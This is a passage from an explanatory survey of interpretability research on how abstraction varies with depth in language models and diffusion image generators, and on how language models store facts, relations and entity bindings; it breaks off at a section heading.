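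Narrow concepts came first in 61–78% of comparisons for most combinations of model and category. This is a moderate tendency, since chance would give 50%. Results for trees fell well outside this range in Gemma-2-9B (89%) and Llama-2-7B (22%). Almeida and colleagues suspect that the tree hierarchy is too flat for a clear order, and found weak evidence that word frequency matters. Single attention heads showed no consistent order.

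The test may also be less direct than it seems, because the breadth of a category is a different property from depending on wide context or staying the same when the wording changes. *Beverage* covers more things than *soda*, but it is also a single word, and a model needs no wider context to recognize it.

Bogdan found a more complicated pattern when he repeated several of his experiments on a larger model, the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct. Relations and analogies were most readable in layers 12 to 16 and layers 25 to 33, with a marked dip between them. None of the tests on the 28-layer model had shown two peaks. In the dip, the attention outputs carried more information about text from before the filler, so the layers there may have been processing wider context for a while. Bogdan suggests that abstraction may rise and fall with depth, or that a large model may run several hierarchies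 in parallel. Either explanation would rule out a steady climb from one level of abstraction to the next.

### Removing and swapping layers

In a more drastic test, Lad and colleagues removed single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy overall, and models with more layers tolerated the changes better. Changing the middle layers did surprisingly little harm, which suggests that these layers don't each do a distinct job that depends on the one before. Changing the first layer did clearly more harm, as did changing the last layer in the Pythia models.

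Lad and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is the residual stream, to which each layer only adds. Let $f$ and $g$ be the additions made by two neighboring layers. In the normal and the swapped order, the stream becomes

$$h+f(h)+g\big(h+f(h)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad h+g(h)+f\big(h+g(h)\big)$$

If neither layer responds much to what the other adds, both orders give roughly $h+f(h)+g(h)$, so the order hardly matters. Removing the first layer, however, loses $f(h)$ altogether. In the experiments, swapping middle layers did less harm than removing them, which fits this reasoning. Neighboring layers must therefore do partly independent work, although the argument does not cover layers that are far apart.

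In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether language models use more layers for harder problems. A question that requires several steps should need later layers for later steps, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. They measured the average depth of the layers that affect later predictions, using math problems of increasing difficulty and questions that chain together more facts. The average did not increase as the problems got harder. In arithmetic problems, information from all the input tokens, including those from later steps, mattered until about the middle of the network.

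Csordás and colleagues also fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model. Each layer corresponded best to the layer at the same relative depth in the other model, so the deeper model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers rather than add new levels of abstraction. This supports comparing models by percentage of depth, but it is hard to reconcile with the extra peak that Bogdan found in a larger Llama. Csordás and colleagues also did not find step-by-step computation, whereas in Sonnet 4.5 *nine* appeared in earlier layers than *seven*. These differences remain unresolved because the two groups used different models and methods, and most of the measurements by Csordás and colleagues come from ten math problems.

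Some claims that layers are redundant are based on how much each layer changes the direction of the activation, measured by cosine similarity, rather than on removing the layer and testing the model. Researchers rate a layer as unimportant if the vector that leaves it points almost the same way as the one that entered. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, May 2026) showed that this method can be badly wrong. Removing layer 16 of the model OLMo lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets, even though that layer barely changes the direction of the activation. A small change can have a large effect if later layers amplify it.

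Hinostroza and colleagues ranked 28 layers in each of three models by both methods. Cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This is a strict test, since a random ranking would place only one layer in 28 correctly on average and miss 96.4% of the time. But cosine similarity also made substantial errors in 53.6% of cases.

They recommend measuring the loss of accuracy after removal, so their criticism does not undermine the removal experiments of Lad and colleagues. But those experiments tested predictions on ordinary text, and a layer that hardly matters there may be essential for a particular task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on one set of math problems and by about 1% on a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of another model, Mistral, raised accuracy on the same math problems by about 25%.

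### Back to words

The model begins converting its activations into a next-token prediction well before the last layer. Lad and colleagues used the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. In the first half of the layers, the decoded predictions moved little toward the model's eventual prediction. After about the midpoint, they moved closer to it, and neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens became more common. In the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumbered those that raise them, which may help the model eliminate unsuitable candidates.

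Csordás and colleagues found a similar change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. Layers in the second half added less to the stream, relative to its size, and mostly strengthened what was already there. The criticism of cosine similarity applies to some of this evidence, but they also observed the effects of skipping layers. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the prediction of the current token but had almost no effect on the computations for later tokens, apart from some layers at the very top. The second half therefore seems to work mainly on predicting the next word.

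This can be consistent with the persistent abstract content that Gurnee and colleagues found up to 92% of depth, because content in the residual stream can remain readable after the layers have stopped adding to it. They also identified the attention heads that specialize in copying such content from one token position to another, mostly in the first half of the band, between about 38% and 65% of depth. After that, a model could still hold the content at each position while passing little new content to later positions.

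In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) found that features from the first layers of Pythia-12B faded in the middle of the network and partly reappeared near the output, most of all in the final layer. They trained sparse autoencoders on individual layers and applied each one to the other layers. A comparison of whole activations also gave three blocks for this model, though with a much longer middle: layers 1 to 3, layers 4 to 35 and layer 36. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers may both capture details of specific tokens. Their autoencoders could use only one feature per input, and the inputs were all exam questions, so the result describes broad directions rather than a full inventory of features.

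The return to tokens is consistent with the loss of language-independent features near the output, and with Cagnetta and Acevedo's finding that how long features last stops increasing, or falls slightly, in the last quarter of the layers. Features in language models therefore tend to become more abstract with depth, but there are many exceptions, and the trend reverses before the output. The reversal begins around the middle of the network when measured by intrinsic dimension or the logit lens, but only in the last tenth when measured by the Jacobian lens.

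## From texture to scene in image generators

Like a language model, a diffusion model has to produce a low-level output. Its last layer estimates the noise at every point of the picture, so features for objects and scenes are most useful before that layer. The model also runs its network many times to make one picture, so its features can differ by noise level as well as by depth.

### One denoising step

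At each step the network receives the noisy picture $z=ax+b\varepsilon$, the noise level and usually a caption, and it returns an estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ of the noise. The program works out what the clean picture would be if the estimate were right, then mixes that picture with slightly less noise:

$$\hat x=\frac{z-b\hat\varepsilon}{a},\qquad z_{\text{next}}=a'\hat x+b'\hat\varepsilon$$

Here $a'$ is slightly larger than $a$, and $b'$ is slightly smaller than $b$. Some generators also add fresh noise at each step. Because the loss is the squared error, the best $\hat x$ is the average of all the pictures that could have produced $z$, weighted by their probability. This average is blurry when the noise is heavy and sharpens as the noise falls. Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, run the process on a compressed version of the picture, and a separate decoder turns the result into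 pixels.

A generator with 28 layers that runs for 50 steps computes 1,400 sets of activations for one picture. Researchers can compare these across layers at a single step, or across steps at a single layer.

### The middle of the network

Older diffusion models use a U-Net, whose first half shrinks the image grid in stages and whose second half enlarges it. At its narrowest point, Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an 8 × 8 grid for a 512 × 512 pixel image, so each position corresponds to a 64 × 64 pixel area. Long skip connections carry fine detail directly from the first half to the second, so the middle layers can represent more abstract content.

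In diffusion transformers, abstract features seem to gather in the middle layers, even though every layer keeps the same grid and nothing in the network's shape forces them there. In *LayerSync*, Haghighi, van Delft and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the layers of SiT, a diffusion transformer, to classify and segment images. Performance rose with depth and peaked before the final layers. The layers fell into three groups by similarity: an early group for local features, a middle group for global ones and a final group that converts them back into output. *A-SelecT* (2026) likewise found that middle layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 were best for telling flower species apart, and *Diff-Feat* (2025) reports a similar pattern in several other transformers.

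The early layers are less well understood. *A-SelecT*, following earlier research, describes them as coarse and the late layers as detailed, whereas Haghighi and colleagues describe the early layers as local. *No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) reports that features in two transformers go from coarse to fine as the layers get deeper and as the noise falls. These descriptions may conflict less than they appear to, because "coarse" may mean that a layer represents the overall layout, or only that its features are still poorly developed.

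Haghighi and colleagues also found that abstract features help with generation itself. They added a term to the loss that pulls the activations of an early layer toward those of a later, semantically richer one. With this term, the largest SiT model reached about the same image quality after 160 passes through the training data as the ordinary model did after 1,400.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on why the middle of a network suits abstract features, reported in *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections*. They argue that a diffusion model first suppresses noise, then reconstructs the clean image internally, and finally predicts the noise. For that last step, it needs the original noise again. A U-Net can send the noise around the middle through its skip connections, but a standard transformer has to carry it through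 the same layers that represent the image.

To test this, they trained two transformers on ImageNet that differed only in whether they had long skip connections. They used each model's features to match corresponding points in pairs of pictures, such as the same body part on two animals. The model with skip connections matched 41.1% of the points correctly, compared with 34.7% for the model without them. The model with skip connections also made better pictures, which could have explained the difference. But after only a quarter of the training, when its pictures were slightly worse than those of the fully trained model without skip connections, it still matched 38.9%.

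### Adding noise and removing it again

Comparing layers doesn't reveal which features depend on the noise level. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) studied this by adding noise to a photograph up to step $t$ of 1,000, running a diffusion model backward from there to remove the noise, and comparing the new picture with the original. The model, a U-Net trained on ImageNet, received no class labels, so it was not directed to restore the same kind of object.

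With little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. At a certain noise level, the object suddenly became something else, but parts of the original often survived in the new picture. A dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the headlights. In another series, a leopard's colors and black spots reappeared on a butterfly.

To measure these changes, Sclocchi and colleagues used 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet class. They passed each original and its restored version through ConvNeXt Base, an image classifier, and computed the cosine similarity of their activations at every layer. They standardized the activations first so that values common to all images would not inflate the similarity. They used the classifier's early layers to represent low-level features and its final class scores to represent the object.

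As the noise increased, similarity in the early layers declined smoothly, but similarity in the class scores stayed high until about step 500 of 1,000, then dropped sharply. Beyond this point the order reversed, and the new picture resembled the original most in the earliest layers. ResNet classifiers of various sizes showed the same pattern.

In these experiments, small-scale features could persist after the object's identity was lost. This corrects a common description of diffusion models. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the 2020 paper that popularized them, stated that only large-scale features survive heavy noise.

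### Why the class changes suddenly

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the transition with the Random Hierarchy Model, in which a class label expands through several levels into a string of symbols. The rules form a tree, so the team could calculate the best possible denoising exactly. The calculation combines the symbols' probabilities at each parent, level by level up to the class, then sends information back down the tree.

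Let $p$ be the probability assigned to the correct symbol at one level. On average over the random rules, the probability one level up is

$$p'=\frac{c+gw}{c+w},\qquad c=p^s,\quad w=f\,(1-c),\quad g=\frac{m-1}{mv-1}$$

As before, $s$ is the number of children per symbol, $v$ the number of symbols, $m$ the number of synonyms, and $f$ the share of possible strings that the rules allow. The probability that all the children are right is $c$. When $f$ is small, a wrong combination of children usually breaks the rules, so the rules exclude most errors at the parent and leave them only a small weight $w$. The factor $g$ accounts for wrong combinations that are synonyms of the right one.

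Sclocchi and colleagues used 32 symbols, eight synonyms per symbol, strings of two symbols and ten levels, so $f$ is one quarter. If the noise leaves each correct symbol at the bottom level with a probability of 0.35, applying the formula ten times gives the correct class a probability of 0.97. Starting from 0.25 gives 0.03, which is chance for 32 classes. Each level corrects errors from the level below if the starting probability is above about 0.29, and adds to them if it is lower. More levels make the transition sharper. If $sf$ is greater than 1, even slight noise makes the class unrecoverable in a deep enough tree.

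Bottom-level symbols have no such tipping point, because each symbol's noisy value is direct evidence about that symbol. Some therefore remain recognizable after the class is lost, and the denoiser produces a string of a different class that includes them. The exact calculation and the activations of a convolutional network trained to classify such strings both reproduced the sudden loss of the class and the reversal of the levels.

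The survival of low-level parts is better evidence for nested structure than the sudden change of class alone. A simpler theory, in which each class is a separate cluster of pictures, also predicts the sudden change, but Sclocchi and colleagues show that it does not predict the survival of the parts. The evidence is still indirect, because photographs have no known rules and a classifier's layers are only a rough substitute for the levels of a tree. Favero later confirmed the predicted transition in language as well.

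Noise falls during generation instead of rising, so the theory implies that a picture's class settles around a critical noise level, before many of its details do. During training, diffusion models learn in the opposite order, acquiring local consistency before global consistency.

### Objects and depth in earlier generators

Before diffusion models, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into a picture in a single pass. A second network learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to make pictures that the second network classifies as real. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for units in GANs that correspond to objects. They compared where a unit was active with where a segmentation program found, say, trees in the finished picture, as the survey *Generative Adversarial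 Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes. They then forced the matching units off or on and measured whether trees disappeared or appeared. This was early evidence that a generator can have features for whole objects and use them.

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, asked whether Stable Diffusion represents the geometry of a scene even though its training images included no depth information. They generated pictures in 15 steps and used two existing vision models to label each picture's main object and the distance of each pixel. Then they trained linear probes to predict these labels from the generator's activations, using 246 pictures for training and 371 for testing.

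The Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two regions divided by the sum of their areas, measured how well the probes identified the main object. At the last step the probes averaged 0.85, while the best probe on an untrained copy of the network reached 0.30. The error in predicted depth was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the untrained copy. Training had therefore produced these representations, since probes could not get the same results from random features.

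The probes improved quickly during the first five steps and little after that. At step 2 they could already outline the main object, although the picture still looked like noise. At step 5 the probe on the generator scored 0.84, while a probe on the image decoder scored 0.15, so the information came from the network and was hard to read from the noisy picture.

Chen and colleagues then changed the activations during the first five steps so that the object probe's output placed the object in a different location. They kept the caption and starting noise the same. In the finished pictures, the object overlapped the new location with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.46. A similar intervention on depth reduced the error relative to the altered depth map from 1.02 to 0.63. The generator thus uses the representation, at least in the early steps. Interventions in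 later steps could not effectively move the object.

### When composition becomes fixed

Later studies used sparse autoencoders to look beyond the main object and depth. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained them on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a U-Net that can make a picture in one step. One block seemed to specialize in composition, one in detail and one in style. When the researchers transferred features between pictures, those from the "detail" block worked best for adding or removing objects, and those from the "style" block for changing colors and backgrounds. The features also worked without retraining in the standard SDXL model, which takes many steps.

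In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) compared features over time by training separate autoencoders on the first, middle and last of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 50 steps. They labeled each feature with the objects that tended to appear where it was active, then used the active features to predict where each object in the caption would end up.

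Activations from the first step already predicted the rough layout. The predicted and actual regions overlapped by about 0.26 on average, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For two regions of equal size, this means about 41% of each lies inside the other. Some of the overlap could come from the typical positions of objects, such as sky at the top. Accuracy rose until the middle of the process and then leveled off, though the features became more specific. By the last step, the region for a church no longer included its doors and windows, which probably had their own features.

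Tinaz and colleagues intervened during the first 40% of the process, the next 40% or the last 20% to see what could still be changed. They tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. They also added features across the whole picture for a cartoon look, a beach and paintings.

| Stage | Layout predicted from features | Attempt to move an object | Attempt to change the style |
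|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Roughly right | Succeeds | Changes the layout instead |
| Middle | Close to final accuracy | Fails | Succeeds |
| Final | Accurate | Fails | Changes only minor textures |

In one middle-stage attempt to move a book, the book stayed in place and a teacup in the target area turned into a second book. So the model could still change what an object was after fixing its position. This fits the results of Sclocchi and colleagues only loosely, since their noise levels and steps don't correspond directly to Stable Diffusion's.

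The order from layout to style to texture is not a simple order of abstraction either, because a painting style can be at least as abstract as the position of a dog. The early failure to change style is weaker evidence than the later failures to move objects, because Tinaz and colleagues matched style features across stages by the names of the objects associated with them. The feature they added early may not have represented style at all.

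Layout depended less on depth than on time, and all three blocks examined contained it. The middle block gave the least accurate outlines because its grid is coarsest, even though the middle of a U-Net tends to hold the most abstract features.

### Following features across steps and blocks

Separate autoencoders make it hard to tell whether a feature at one step is the same as a feature at another. A single autoencoder for all steps has a different problem, because activations carry over so much from one step to the next that its features mostly describe what was already there. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, subtract the part of each activation that a linear map can predict from the previous one:

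$$r_i=h_i-(W_i h_{i-1}+b_i)$$

Researchers recorded activations at six points in the process and trained one autoencoder on the first activation and the five remainders. In this autoencoder, 64% of the features acted mainly at a single transition, compared with 4% in an autoencoder trained on the raw activations.

As a test, the researchers switched the caption partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They then used the five features that changed most to estimate when the switch happened. The estimate was right in 60% of 1,160 trials, compared with 25% by chance. The autoencoder trained on raw activations did no better than chance. In a smaller test on a diffusion transformer, the new method again located changes better than an autoencoder that received the step number as an extra input.

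Not all late features respond to textures. One that becomes active over the last steps responds to necklaces on display busts, so a late feature can be quite specific to a kind of object. However, Yeung and colleagues examined only one layer of each model and did not establish what individual features mean or cause.

In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) studied depth and noise level together by training one dictionary on four blocks of SDXL's U-Net and all 50 denoising steps. For most concepts, the earliest of the four blocks contributed most throughout, but its share generally fell as the noise decreased, while the shares of the middle and later blocks grew. Some features for trains and horses in the early block faded as others in a later block became active. The location of a concept in the network can therefore shift during generation, so depth and noise level are not independent.

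One feature was general enough to respond to the bodies of cats, dogs and horses. When Lei and Yao removed a horse's features, a person sometimes appeared with the horse's outline, as if the model had fixed the layout before the object. When they removed a green truck, the green remained and spread into the background, so the features for color and object were at least partly separate. Painting styles were harder to remove than objects because they depend on many features across the whole picture.

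These observations depend on the dictionary, which leaves about 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Its training also rewarded similar codes in different blocks, which produced some of the sharing. The selected features changed considerably with the random seed, so Lei and Yao averaged over several seeds.

There is less evidence from transformers, but it is consistent with this. In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) found features for classes, parts of scenes and three-dimensional structure in PixArt-α, along with a progression from coarse to fine during generation. They took the activations from the second-to-last layer, so abstract features are evidently still present there, even if they are easiest to use in the middle layers.

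### Why stacking latent variables was not enough

Nobody assigns levels of abstraction to the layers of a diffusion model. Researchers had earlier tried to build the levels into another kind of generator, the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder $q(z\mid x)$ describes a picture $x$ by random "latent" variables $z$, and its decoder $p(x\mid z)$ generates a picture from them. Training maximizes a lower bound on the probability of the data:

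$$\log p(x)\ge \mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the latent variables close to a simple distribution. A hierarchical VAE stacks these variables, so $z_3$ generates $z_2$, $z_2$ generates $z_1$, and $z_1$ generates the picture. One might expect $z_3$ to represent the object and $z_1$ its texture.

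Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, gave two reasons why this need not happen. If training succeeds perfectly, the encoder and decoder define the same relationship between pictures and $z_1$. A program can then start with any picture, sample $z_1$ with the encoder, sample a new picture with the decoder, and repeat. Under mild conditions, this produces the right distribution of pictures without using $z_2$ or $z_3$. The bottom variables alone therefore contain enough information, and the model can meet its training goal without a hierarchy above them.

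The second reason is that most such models connect the levels with Gaussian distributions, which have a single peak. But an object's parts can be arranged in several quite different ways. A face may turn left or right, for example, and the average of the two is not a good face. If $z_3$ stood for "face" and $z_2$ for the positions of its parts, a single peak could not describe both poses. Training therefore favors variables with simple relations to each other over variables that represent wholes and parts.

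In a three-level VAE trained on handwritten digits, sampling from the bottom level alone gave pictures about as good as sampling from the full model. When Zhao and colleagues varied one level at a time, on both digits and photographs of house numbers, the top level controlled nearly everything and the others only minor details, so texture, shape and identity were not separated by level.

Their alternative, the Variational Ladder Autoencoder, connects some latent variables to the picture through few layers and others through many, with no hierarchy among the variables themselves. The short connections can produce simple properties, but complex ones need the long connections. On handwritten digits, the three groups of variables came to control stroke width, then width and tilt, then mostly the digit's identity. On faces, the groups controlled the color of the surroundings, then skin and hair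 color, then identity, and finally pose. The contrast with the stacked model was clear, though Zhao and colleagues judged the groups by looking at generated pictures.

Other designs kept the stack but changed how it learns. In *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (2016), Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues had already linked the encoder's estimate at each level to the decoder's prediction there. They found that the model used more of its levels, provided that training introduced the second term of the bound gradually and normalized the activations. Zhao and colleagues objected that the decoder was still an ordinary stack, with the same two limitations. Later models such as BIVA and NVAE developed the link further, and *Learning deep autoregressive models for hierarchical data* (2021) calls it essential for training them efficiently. This made deep stacks practical, but it does not guarantee that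 their upper variables are more abstract.

Diffusion models do not have to learn an encoder, because the process that adds noise is fixed in advance. As Zhao and colleagues pointed out, they therefore have no ready-made latent variables to use as features, so researchers have to look for features in the network's activations.

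## How models represent entities and the relations between them

An image generator can show how two objects relate by where it places them. A language model has no such layout, and it relies on relations learned in training and relations given in the prompt. For example, it may have stored in its weights during training that Apple owns Beats Music. But if a prompt begins *Ann has the key, Bob has the map*, the weights don't contain these facts, so the model has to represent them in its activations.

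### Recalling a stored fact

A tokenizer may split the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into *Piet*, *ro*, *Men* and *nea*. As with *photoperiodism*, the model can combine the whole name only from the last piece onward. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced what happens from there in two older models, the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. The study used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as *Beats Music is owned by*, and included only those that the model completed correctly.

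Their main method, attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another by setting the attention between them to zero. They did this in several neighboring layers at once, because information could otherwise pass through the next layer. Blocking the answer position's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%, and this effect came in earlier layers. The answer position therefore receives the relation first and information about the entity later.

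Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the name's last token contains by then, and took the top 50 words. For *Iron Man*, these included *Marvel*, *suit*, *armor* and *Stark*. In later layers, nearly half of the 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity, not counting common words. In GPT-2's starting vectors, the share was only about 19%, even for the best token in a name.

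Most of these attributes come from the early MLPs. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at the name's last token reduced the share of related words in layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. Earlier work by Kevin Meng and others had emphasized MLPs in the middle layers.

Attention then brings the requested attribute to the answer position. In 68% of the prompts, the model's answer was the top word decoded from attention's contribution at that position in at least one layer, compared with 31% for MLPs. At the name's token, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention does more than copy the most prominent attribute. Some of the knowledge seems to be in the attention heads. In GPT-2, a head's weights already linked the name to the answer in 30% of the cases where attention supplied it, and in GPT-J,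 39%.

The knockout results are the strongest evidence in this account because they show how an intervention changes the model's answer. The evidence about attributes is weaker because Geva and colleagues intervened on the MLPs but measured the effect with the logit lens, which is only approximate.

Later work has complicated this account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) used interventions to compare model families. It confirmed that early MLPs are important for recall in GPT-type models, but found that attention contributed more than the MLPs in Qwen-type models. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as several contributions that add up to the answer. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that they could change a stored fact by editing weights outside the layers where tracing methods had located it, so locating a fact does not establish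 where engineers must edit it.

### Relations as linear maps

If the activation at a name already contains many attributes, a relation such as *is the capital of* might be a fixed operation that picks one of them out. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear map per relation is enough:

$$o\approx W_r\,s+b_r$$

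Here $s$ is the activation at the name, $o$ is the later activation that leads to the answer, and $r$ is the relation. The matrix $W_r$ is a Jacobian averaged over a few examples, much as in the Jacobian lens, and the vector $b_r$ is the average of what remains.

Faithfulness measures how often the map leads to the same word as the full model. On this measure, the map beat random guessing for every relation and predicted the model's behavior on most of them. Simpler versions did worse, including one that only added a fixed vector to $s$, like the step from *king* to *queen* in word2vec.

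The map failed for some relations, including a company's CEO and the task a tool performs. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, yet no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness on this relation. The facts were evidently in the model, and Hernandez and colleagues conclude that it retrieves them by a more complicated, nonlinear computation.

Faithfulness is better evidence than a probe's accuracy in one respect, because the map is computed from the model's derivatives rather than trained on labels. But a linear map can agree with the model's answers while only approximating a nonlinear computation. A stricter test is to intervene by using the map to change an activation, then check whether the model's answer changes too.

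### Categories within categories

Relations such as category membership can form chains. For example, Cairo is part of Egypt, which is part of Northern Africa, which is part of Africa. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues applied linear maps to chains from five domains, in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The chains linked locations by *part of* and items in the other domains by *is a*. Each level had its own map, with one for the step from city to country and another for the step from country to region.

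The researchers fitted each map to only eight examples and kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice test. They then tested the maps on separate branches of the tree. For example, they fitted maps to places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on places in Asia and Africa.

Running a map backward turns a category into a direction that its members should share. If $o_c$ is the activation for category $c$, the direction is

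$$v_c\propto W_r^{\dagger}(o_c-b_r)$$

where $W_r^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W_r$. To read the category of a new item, Sakata and colleagues chose the direction with the largest inner product with the item's activation. To change the category from $c$ to $c'$, they edited the activation at the item's last token in every layer:

$$h\leftarrow h+\beta\,\|h\|\,(v_{c'}-v_c)$$

The edit counted as a success if the model then gave the new category a higher probability than the old one. It turned the baseball player Hank Aaron into a soccer player, for example, but failed to turn LeBron James from a basketball player into a tennis player. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels, were:

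| Domain | Example | Category read correctly | Edit succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Cairo, Egypt | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | Information retrieval, information systems | 52% | 35% |
| People | Lionel Messi, soccer player | 89% | 65% |
| Organizations | Toyota, automotive company | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | Panther, Carnivora | 72% | 57% |

Directions from an ordinary linear classifier did worse on both tests. For people, they scored 63% and 32%, even though the classifier was trained on some of the test data.

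The success of the edits also depended on the wording of the prompt. The results in the table come from multiple-choice prompts. With short sentences such as *Toyota is a*, edits to Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 57–92% of the time. Results also improved for Qwen3 14B, where the directions had seemed to have little influence. Its success rate for organisms rose from 12% with multiple-choice prompts to at least 38% with short sentences. The weak multiple-choice result is therefore less informative about how this model stores categories than it first seemed.

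Both reading and editing worked best when the researchers kept about 150–250 dimensions of the inverse map, out of the 3,072 to 5,120 in these models' activations. The dimensions that matter differ between domains. The researchers could often use a map fitted to one domain to read categories in another, but edits made with it succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. Someone who tested only reading would therefore have overestimated how much the domains share.

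Sakata and colleagues also compared the overall shape of the categories in different domains, using a method that tracks how clusters and loops form when nearby points are joined. The distance between two domains was typically 0.3–2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a domain and nouns from ordinary text. They conclude that hierarchies have a similar structure across domains, even though they lie in different subspaces. They based this conclusion on geometry alone and did not test it with interventions. Some of the difference in distance could also arise because the category directions had passed through a fitted map, whereas the nouns' activations had not.

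The model need not store each chain, such as city, country, region and continent, as a unit. Separate maps for each level, applied to Llama 3.1 8B's activations, placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, but correctly in Eastern Asia and Asia. They also placed dolphins among the cetaceans, but cetaceans among the fish.

### A fact that takes two steps

Some questions require using one stored fact to find another. To complete *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is*, a person would first think of Texas and then of Austin. A model might do the same, or it might have memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes this prompt, using the same tracing method they used to compare languages. The method uses a simplified substitute for the model, with 30 million features, and maps how those features affect each other and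 the output.

The map showed a two-step path from Dallas to *Austin*. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, although *Texas* appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Features for the word *capital* activated others that promote the name of a capital as the next word, and these combined with the Texas features to produce *Austin*. The map also contained a shortcut from Dallas to *Austin* that operated alongside the two-step path.

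Because the map describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital. The two parts of the question therefore contribute separately to the answer.

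They then replaced the intermediate step. They collected the features for California from a prompt about Oakland. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered *Sacramento*. The prompt still contained *Dallas*, so the new answer depended on the inserted California features. Features for replacements that were not US states sometimes changed the answer only when activated more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into this computation.

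The swap is direct evidence that the Texas features can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the shortcut usually contributes. The researchers also pushed the suppressed features below zero instead of switching them off, which may create activations that normal text never produces. The Dallas prompt was a success they selected, and the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

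### Relations that exist only in the prompt

The sentences *Ann has the key, Bob has the map* and *Ann has the map, Bob has the key* activate the same concepts in a model. To tell them apart, the model also has to link each person to the right object, which researchers call binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a label to both members of a pair. Suppose that $e$ is the person, $a$ is the thing that goes with them, and $k$ is the number of the pair. The activations at the two words are then

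$$h_{\text{entity}}=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad h_{\text{attribute}}=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

The vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the labels, or binding IDs. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose label matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly in LLaMA 30B, using texts about two people who each live in the capital of a named country. To isolate the labels, they averaged activations over 500 samples and subtracted the average for the first pair from the average for the second. This largely cancels out the particular names and countries, leaving the difference between the labels. They could then swap only the labels and check whether the model's answers still matched the text.

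| Labels exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The evidence comes entirely from interventions on the model's activations. Swapping one set of labels reversed the model's answers, and swapping both sets restored them. If the swaps had merely damaged the activations, two should have been worse than one. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

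The labels also worked across tasks. With three pairs, labels from a task about colored shapes gave 71% accuracy on the task about capitals, compared with 88% for labels from the capitals task itself and 33% by chance. Larger models followed the predicted pattern more closely. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used another method, and they tested at most three pairs at a time.

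An entity in real text usually has several relations. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes that language models represent them in a grid, with one cell for each combination of an entity and a relation. For example, one cell would hold what Ann has, and another would hold where she lives.

### Retrieving one pair among many

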